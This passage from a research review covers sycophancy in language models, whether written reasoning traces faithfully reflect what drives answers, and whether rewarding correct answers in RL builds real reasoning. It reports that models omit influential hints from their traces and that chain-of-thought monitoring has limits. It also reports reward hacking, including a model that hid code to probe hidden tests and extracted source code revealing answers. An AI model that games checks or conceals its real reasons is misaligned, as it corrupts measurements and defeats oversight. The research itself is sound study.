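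*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared good and bad rebuttals. Rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct, which suggests that models partly responded to the appearance of an argument. But models were less likely to accept a rebuttal when their first answer was right. Another model gave each argument in 319 pairs a score out of 25. Successful rebuttals scored on average 0.89 points higher than the arguments they defeated, which is weak evidence that models are sensitive to the quality of arguments.

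*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared how four small open models responded to pressure and to real evidence. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received either a reference note supporting the right answer or the same information presented as the user's opinion.

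| Model | Gives up a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the user states the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The first two columns of percentages aren't directly comparable, because they come from different questions and the questions a model got wrong were probably harder. Comparing models with each other is safer. Qwen3-8B used evidence nearly as often as Gemma but yielded to pressure only about a third as often, so it was better at distinguishing evidence from pressure. All four models also gave the information less weight when it came from the user. This is the opposite of flattery and may be reasonable, since a reference note is usually more reliable than someone's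 opinion.

The evidence in this experiment always supported the correct answer, while the arguments in *Who Flips?* never did. A better test would give the same model sound and unsound arguments of equal length and confidence, for both right and wrong answers.

### Talking a model out of arithmetic

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five well-established facts, including that the Earth is round, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. For each model and fact, they held five separate conversations, each with up to 20 challenges.

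None of the challenges included evidence against the fact itself. In some, the user appealed to friendship and trust. In others, the user argued that the model only repeats training data it can't verify, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised how it argued.

Every model gave way on some path. Older models typically did so within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but gave way after sceptical arguments about whether they could know anything.

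These results don't show how often models give way, because Sokol and colleagues counted a failure if a model gave way in even one of the five conversations. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way, though doing so is much less serious than agreeing that the Earth is flat. And they didn't test people, some of whom might also give way after 20 rounds.

Even so, a single failure on 2 + 2 = 4 is troubling. According to the sceptical argument, a model that can't verify its training data should be equally uncertain of every claim. If so, the argument counts just as much against the user's claim that the Earth is flat. A sensible person who couldn't find the flaw in the argument would assume there was one and keep her belief, like the mathematician faced with a proof that 1 = 2. Sokol and colleagues report that the models instead held their position while they had rebuttals and withdrew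 it when they had none left. The models were responding to the state of the debate, but they gave too little weight to the evidence they already had.

Sokol and colleagues think people protect their core beliefs even when they can't answer an objection, so they treat the failures as evidence that these beliefs aren't core beliefs. But they note that people often protect core beliefs by making up excuses. Someone who defended the belief that the Earth is round in that way would be no more responsive to reasons than a committed flat-Earther, so it matters both whether a belief survives a challenge and why.

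It is also unclear whether the models changed their view or only complied, since some prompts demanded that the model state the falsehood plainly as "shared ground". On Scanlon's account, a real change of belief should affect the model's other answers. An experimenter could test for this by asking a model to add up a restaurant bill just after it has agreed that 2 + 2 = 5.

### When is it reasonable to defer to a user?

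A model should take into account that users are sometimes right. Suppose a user objects to 60% of a model's wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. If the model was 95% sure that the program prints 12, then after an objection it should still be 76% sure (0.095 / (0.095 + 0.03)). If it was only 70% sure, its confidence should fall to 28% (0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18)). If the user objects to right and wrong answers equally often, the objection should not change the model's confidence. Repeating an objection adds very little, because it comes from the same person with the same grounds.

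Users also know some things far better than any model does, such as where it hurts or what they meant by a question, so a model that defers to them about these things isn't being sycophantic.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy is ordinary learning from the prompt that gives too much weight to the user's opinion. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same wrong claims from different sources. The models followed credible sources, such as an expert or a lookup tool, more often than the user. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

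Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both cases. This is good evidence that the models weren't agreeing just to please the user in that conversation, although a habit of agreeing learned from people's approval could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

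A model can resist the user without being responsive to reasons. When Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had initially got wrong, and suggested the right answers to them, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus would do better on a test of sycophancy alone, but Sonnet's answers depended more on who made the suggestion. Some of Opus's resistance may be justified if it had better grounds for its first answers. In Huang and Zhang's moral cases, however, pressure didn't shift Opus 5's answers even when they were almost evenly split.

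A score that only counts changed answers can mislead, because stubborn and pliable models both fail to distinguish reasons from cues. *FIGS* (2026) applied such a score to 55 conversations in which the user introduced valid new evidence. The score recorded a change of side in 25, and a second judge considered 14 of those 25 acceptable.

*BASIL* (2025) found that when a model gives evidence too little weight, a user's opinion sometimes pushes its stated probability closer to the correct one. The model's answer then improves for a bad reason, which can hide how little weight it gave the evidence.

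It is hard to make a model less sycophantic without making it stubborn. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task. It gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when given evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helped, but didn't always improve both. Shapira and colleagues found a possible cause, which is that some of the same weights support both sycophancy and accepting good corrections. In each of two small open models, they set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero. The models deferred less to users and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for the 1,000 weights that most supported accepting those corrections, about a third were the same ones.

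## Does the reasoning a model writes down produce its answer?

A model may adopt a user's suggestion and write reasoning that never mentions it. Suppose someone asks which of four drugs is unsafe with grapefruit juice and adds "I think it's B". The model discusses the chemistry of each drug and concludes that the answer is B. The user's remark may have decided the answer, even though the chemistry appears to be the model's reason.

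Such a trace can mislead a reader in two ways. It may have no effect on the answer, so that the model would have chosen B whatever it had written. Or it may help produce the answer but leave out something else that mattered, such as the remark. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it gives the considerations that produced the answer. An experimenter has to change the trace to learn whether it affects the answer. To find omissions, she has to change the prompt and, if the answer changes, check whether the trace mentions what changed it.

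### Through the trace or around it

Suppose the model answers B in 20% of runs without the remark and in 70% with it. The remark's *total effect* is 50 percentage points. Some of this may occur because the remark changes what the model writes in the trace, and some may occur independently of the trace. The experimenter can separate these two effects by moving traces between prompts.

| | Trace written without the remark | Trace written after the remark |
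|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the remark | B in 20% of runs | B in 60% of runs |
| Prompt with the remark | B in 30% of runs | B in 70% of runs |

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, define the two parts roughly as follows:

indirect effect = P(B | no remark, trace written after the remark) − P(B | no remark, original trace)

direct effect = P(B | remark, original trace) − P(B | no remark, original trace)

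Here the indirect effect is 60 − 20 = 40 points and the direct effect is 30 − 20 = 10 points. Most of the remark's influence passes through the trace, even if the trace never mentions the remark. For example, the remark might have led the model to focus on facts that favour B.

The two effects don't always add up to the total effect. If the remark and the trace written after it had together produced B in 90% of runs, the total effect would be 70 points, and 20 of those points would occur only when both were present.

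### Changing the trace

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that biased examples in a prompt could change a model's answer while its written reasoning gave some other explanation. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the written reasoning affected the answer. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to an assistant with 175 billion parameters, whose reasoning averaged four sentences. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

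The last two columns of the table give, roughly, the average share of answers that differed from the original.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Changed when the trace was cut short | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

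In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When a mistake inserted into the model's written reasoning changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and picked 4.67%, a nearby option. It was clearly using the written reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the reasoning or may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a good reasoner would.

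Lanham and colleagues also replaced the traces with rows of dots, which didn't raise accuracy, and reworded them, which hardly lowered it. So the benefit seems to have come from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording. But a trace can affect the answer without improving it much: on the logic questions, cutting the trace short often changed the answer, yet the whole trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

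A trace with no effect on the answer can still be accurate. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance from the rash and fever, then write those symptoms down. Her notes didn't cause the diagnosis, but they give her reasons, because the same symptoms led to both. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found some evidence of this pattern in models. The internal features that a model used in both its reasoning and its answer had, on average, 88% of the effect of all the features that predicted the answer. They mattered about as much when the model answered directly.

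More recent work suggests that the later parts of long traces often matter least. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that on tasks with simple answers, models write some steps after settling on an answer, and cutting the trace at that point makes little difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research in which reasoning had less and less effect after the first 70% to 85% of the trace.

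*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning happens in the network's hidden states. It sets three sensible conditions for concluding that the written text does the reasoning instead: changing a relevant step should change the answer, an equally long text without that content should help less, and the model should not settle on its answer before the text reaches it. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results meet the first two conditions, but the researchers didn't examine the network's hidden states, so they can't tell whether the third is met.

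### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models acknowledged the hints that influenced them. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The written reasoning was longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so the models weren't simply being brief.

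Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes made the traces more faithful, but the gains were modest and levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising, since a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether the model reports how it got there.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. So 25% isn't typical of reasoning models. However, the rates depend on what counts as acknowledgement, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

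A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. That goes beyond the evidence, because a trace can mention a hint without relying on it, as in "the user suggests C, but that is wrong". *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore distinguishes traces that never mention the hint, traces that mention it but don't depend on it, and traces that use it as a reason.

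Zaman and Srivastava think many traces that omit an influence on the answer are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that affects a network's output. They tested three small models with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When a model switched to the suggested answer, its trace left out the hint at least 80% of the time. But when they sampled 16 traces per question, Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor in at least one of them nearly 90% of the time. This is only weakly reassuring, because a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its traces would reach the same rate (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and users normally see one trace at most.

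Their measurements of direct and indirect effects are better evidence. When the hint was the professor's opinion, traces classed as silent had a significant indirect effect in all three models and on all three tasks. When metadata in the prompt revealed the answer, most of the effect did not pass through the trace. However, the automated judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint found only 31% of actual mentions, so some of the traces classed as silent probably did mention it.

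*Thought Branches* (2025) dealt with this problem by hand-picking 40 silent traces and moving increasingly long portions of them into prompts without the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used the same method on medical questions. They added one sentence to each question, either a fabricated clinical finding that favoured a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was right. They selected 40 traces in which a small version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong option without mentioning the added sentence. They moved the beginning of each trace into a prompt without that sentence and had the model finish the trace 30 times.

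The model's chance of giving the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the trace with fabricated findings, but not until 72% of the way through with bare assertions. So the silent traces carried the influence of the added sentence, and a false finding seems to shape the reasoning earlier than an assertion does. The late rise with assertions is harder to interpret, because the study didn't include ordinary traces for comparison, and models may commit to an answer late in those too.

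### Ordinary questions

Planted hints make it easy to know what influenced a model, but they are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. The study gave models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second.

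Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs. In one, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. But it also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, once arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model did much worse on one version and its errors fit a general preference for answering yes or no to that kind of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning trace. They estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous, so the lowest rates are hard to distinguish from zero.

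Reversing a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, in which case each trace could accurately reflect the facts the model used. This may explain some of the unfaithful pairs. In the typical model, 52% of them involved only inconsistent facts. But in 18%, the model kept its facts consistent and changed its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

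A preference for saying no is not a reason to think that one place isn't south of another. In these cases, the model doesn't report what influenced it or respond to the reasons, since reversing the question should reverse the answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues studied problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition, and found a different fault in solutions that reached the correct answer. For one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which an equation had whole-number solutions. It tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, saw that they failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though it had shown no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step invalid. The answer was right, but the written argument gave no good reason to believe it. Models trained to reason at length made such jumps less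 often.

### Evidence from inside the network

Most of these experiments infer the process from a model's inputs and outputs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a more direct method called *circuit tracing*. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how researchers build a simplified copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret and train those parts to reproduce what the original parts do. They can then follow how internal features affect one another and the next word, for example when a model writes a rhyming couplet. In principle, researchers could use this method to find out whether the chemistry or the user's remark led to answer B. But it reveals how the original model works only to the extent that the copy works the same way.

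Zaman and Srivastava used a simpler method that translates a network's intermediate activations into words. In traces that never mentioned the professor, these translations often included words from the hint, especially near the word "answer", after words like "however" and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the hint was still active while the model wrote the trace. It doesn't show that the hint affected the answer, so they also measured the hint's direct and indirect effects.

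Friedman and Duede argue that we can't determine what a model believes from internal evidence alone. A model might represent B as the answer because it believes B, or because it has merely accepted B for the conversation, as a lawyer may accept a client's story for a trial. A program trained to detect "true" statements in the activations could respond in either case. Friedman and Duede propose varying the evidence and the practical stakes separately, since belief should respond to the evidence, while acceptance should respond to the stakes as well. This seems right, and it means experimenters still need behavioural tests to interpret what they find inside a model.

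Interpretability tools are also still limited in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of a small Qwen model's behaviour and found that these tools added nothing to what could be learned from reading the transcript.

### When a model can't do without the trace

Some researchers reply that traces are most dependable where they matter most, on tasks that a model can't do without writing out steps. Lanham and colleagues' results support this. The trace affected the model's answers most on algebra, where the model did badly without one. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions. Models also relied more on the trace for harder addition problems.

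The reply is a good one for the steps a task requires. Suppose a model has to add up 40 expenses to decide whether someone qualifies for a tax deduction. If it can't do this without writing down running totals, the totals will be in the trace and a reader can check them. But a tendency to round in the user's favour needs no step of its own, so it can affect every line without the model ever writing it down. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite earlier research which found that programs that monitor traces do well when the task forces the misbehaviour into the reasoning, and worse when the influence is implicit. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* likewise argues that monitoring isn't guaranteed to work just because the model needs the trace.

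Even an imperfect trace can be much more useful for monitoring than a reply alone. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a monitoring program given guidance on what to look for caught 78% of the corrupted decisions when it read an open model's trace, but at most 32% when it read any model's reply alone. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

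### Good reasons that go unreported

A hint that the trace doesn't mention may still be a good reason for the answer. If a pharmacologist says that B is unsafe with grapefruit juice, her opinion is evidence for that claim. A model that gives her opinion some weight is responding to a reason, even if its trace discusses only chemistry. People often leave out such influences too when they explain their answers.

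| | The trace reports the influence | The trace leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| A good reason decided the answer | "The pharmacologist says B, and she would know" | Only chemistry, though her opinion decided it |
| A superficial cue decided the answer | "The last four answers were B, so this one is too" | Only chemistry, though the pattern decided it |

A test of faithfulness shows which column a case belongs in, but finding the row requires varying how good the hint is as evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad did this by attributing the hint to different sources. A bare assertion of a wrong answer raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose that answer by 71 points when attributed to an authority, 53 points with no particular source, and only 4 points when attributed to a patient. A patient is the worst of these sources on a medical exam question, so GPT-5.4 was right to discount the patient's assertion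 most. But it still deferred far too much, given how often it abandoned a better answer of its own.

GPT-5.4's replies left out the assertion 87% of the time and the fabricated findings 52% of the time. A test of faithfulness alone would give the model no credit for ignoring the patient and relying on the authority.

Metadata that contains the answer is excellent evidence about which option is correct, so a model that uses it is responding to a reason for belief. But if using it is cheating, the model has ignored a reason for action, which is that it was supposed to work out the answer.

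Leaving out a good reason still does harm, because nobody can challenge a reason they don't know about. If the pharmacologist was talking about a different drug, the user should reconsider the answer. But a user who has seen only the chemistry can't know that the mistake matters.

### Do models' answers rest on reasons?

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* cites two experiments as evidence that models' outputs lack proper basing. In one, a model suggested ways to make programs run faster. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In the other, it chose settings for training a neural network, and 90% of its explanations matched the measurements, but only 60% of its changes helped.

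These mismatches are weak evidence about basing. In one case, the model recommended a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed the same. So the explanation was false, but the model could still have acted on it. Likewise, a commuter who takes her umbrella because she misread the forecast has acted on a reason, whether or not it rains.

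The failures in the other experiment are similar. In one round, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training and tried a standard remedy, but the error on new data rose from 0.77 to 1.17. A doctor can likewise base a prescription on a correct diagnosis and still choose the wrong drug.

McCain's definition of basing suggests a better test. If an answer rests on the written reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer, and the reasoning should sustain the answer when other causes are removed. Lanham and colleagues tested the first condition by inserting mistakes into the reasoning, which changed about half of the answers on algebra. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested the second by transplanting reasoning traces, which often sustained the wrong answer after the misleading sentence was gone. These results suggest that some answers rest at least partly on what the model wrote, so the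 claim that models systematically lack basing is too strong. That claim is more plausible for many of the yes-or-no answers that Arcuschin and colleagues studied.

A transplanted trace could also cause the answer without its reasons playing any part, much as the sight of Sylvia caused the man's belief about his leg. Traces usually end by stating the answer, and a model that reads "so the answer is B" may simply repeat it. Such repetition probably does not fully explain the effect of the fabricated findings, because they took effect so early in the trace. It is a more serious worry for the bare assertions, and an experimenter could address it by removing every sentence that states or implies the answer.

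A model could base its answer on a fact in the prompt even if its trace had no effect on that answer. In the grapefruit case, an experimenter could test this by adding to the prompt that the manufacturer has replaced the ingredient that makes B unsafe. If the model still answers B whenever the user suggests it, and only then, its answer is based on the suggestion, even if the chemistry in its trace is good.

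## Does rewarding correct answers make a model more responsive to reasons?

Models that write long reasoning traces usually learn to do so through *outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning*, in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is right, regardless of the steps that led to it. Good reasoning reaches the right answer more often than bad reasoning, so this training might make a model more responsive to reasons. But it might also teach the model any trick that passes the check.

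### How the training works

Developers need problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. They then repeat four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, each with its own reasoning trace.
2. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. It compares each reward with the average for that problem.
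4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the above-average solutions more probable and the others less probable.

One common algorithm, GRPO, scores each solution as follows:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The score applies to the whole solution, so a blunder in a solution that ends with the right answer also becomes more probable. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

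*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using this training to produce a model called R1-Zero. The researchers started with a model that had only been pretrained and gave it no human-written examples of reasoning. They rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the required format, which put the reasoning before the answer. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

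R1-Zero's solutions also grew longer. It increasingly checked its work, tried other approaches, and wrote "wait" before going back over a step. The researchers hadn't rewarded these habits directly, so the habits probably spread because they led to more correct answers.

The habits may still have come from people originally. The researchers say the pretraining text included a lot of mathematical reasoning and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions, some of which training could then reinforce. Some of the web pages in the pretraining text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

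R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. To make the finished model's reasoning easier to read, the researchers first trained the model, R1, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. After this training it scored 59% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74%, and further training raised it to 79.8%. The rewards seem to have contributed more to its accuracy than the examples did.

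### One attempt or a hundred

A higher score could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems or that it has become more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve already. Researchers try to tell these apart with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before this training, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other. The table gives the average pass@k for the two problems.

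| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

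Yue and colleagues concluded that rewarding correct answers makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already write, but doesn't teach it new ones. On AIME problems, the base model could solve nearly everything that the trained model could. By contrast, a small model trained on traces written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given. The researchers also found that a base model gave high probability to its trained version's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

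Even if Yue and colleagues are right, training could make a model more responsive to reasons. Someone who notices a relevant fact nine times out of ten is more responsive to it than someone who notices it once in twenty, though both are able to notice it. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will give its user a wrong answer the other 99 times, unless something picks out the right attempt. But if training leaves the model unable to solve a problem it could solve before, that is a loss, because more attempts will not help.

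### Did the base models reason or guess?

A model given many attempts can sometimes reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴).

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Another model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. Training made less difference on two easier sets of problems, and none on a set with many physics problems.

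Wen and colleagues' measure is closer to responsiveness to reasons than pass@k is, but they compared only one pair of models, and the judge was a small model whose verdicts were sometimes contradictory. When Yue and colleagues checked reasoning by hand on the hardest AIME problems the models solved, they found it sound in 5 of the base model's 6 clear cases and 4 of the trained model's 6. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. So guessing probably explains part of the base models' advantage on the AIME, but not the whole pattern.

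### Can the training add new abilities?

Some researchers think Yue and colleagues' models hadn't trained for long enough. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow what a model can solve, while longer training makes it explore more and can expand that range. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that the trained model could solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. An average pass@256 doesn't show these gains. But as training went on, the model lost more problems than it gained, so longer training alone doesn't prevent losses.

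The clearest gains come on tasks that the base model almost never solves. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested an image-reading model on mazes. The base model never solved the more complex ones in 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024 in maths, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, training on maths raised one Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

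*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities out of simpler ones. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰), so it will almost certainly fail in all 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem 35% of the time. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now follow an argument it could almost never complete before. Whether we call this a new ability matters little for responsiveness to reasons.

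Rewards still can't help with a problem if every attempt at it fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of rewards. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), ordinary training raised a small model's pass@256 from 57.8% to 60%, and training with a teacher's help raised it to 70%. These results suggest that rewards work well once a model has some idea of how to solve a problem, but they are weak evidence that rewards can give it that idea.

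### Rewards that have nothing to do with the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. The table shows how much each kind of reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 maths problems, from a starting point of 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
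| The answer the model had given most often before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (half of all solutions, at random) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

A random reward contains no information about which solutions are good, so the model can't have learned from it which considerations matter. The researchers think the training brought out something the model had already learned. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. The solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to over 90%.

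This can't be the whole explanation. If both kinds of solution had stayed as accurate as before, switching entirely to code would have raised the score from 49.4% to 60.9%, only about half the gain from random rewards. At least one kind must also have become more accurate.

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could have an effect. GRPO limits how far an update can change a token's probability, and they argue that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied the same limit and concluded that, under random rewards, the limit mainly changes how varied a model's output is.

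Others suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to test problems that had leaked into the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims that spurious rewards make a model fall back on memorised answers. But the paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had learned to reason about.

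Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, which was too recent for Qwen to have memorised, rewards for correct answers clearly worked better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Rewards for correct answers therefore seem to teach models something that random ones don't, at least on new problems.

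To test whether rewarding correct answers makes a model more responsive to reasons, researchers could train two copies of it, one with real rewards and one with random rewards, and compare their reason rates and cue rates on altered problems. If the copy with real rewards had a higher reason rate and a cue rate that was no higher, the information in the rewards would explain the difference.

### Whatever passes the check

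A right answer earns the same reward whether or not it rests on good reasons. Wen and colleagues prove that training will still favour sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce the right answer. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 30% of the flawed ones do. Sound solutions then get an average score of about 0.97 and flawed ones −0.24, so sound reasoning should become more common.

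But flawed solutions are four times as numerous in this example, so they make up 57% of the rewarded solutions (0.24 / 0.42), and each receives the same reward as a sound one. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that such rewards don't ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer.

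The proof also fails when a shortcut passes the check more often than a real attempt does. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, and the check runs it on three lists. If the model tries to write a real sorting program, it might pass 40% of the time, because it often makes mistakes. A program that just prints the three expected results might pass 95% of the time. Rewards will then make the second kind of program more common, even though it can't sort any other list. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using a neural network to score R1-Zero's answers because they had found that models learn to exploit such scorers.

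In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found how much such behaviour can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

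| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
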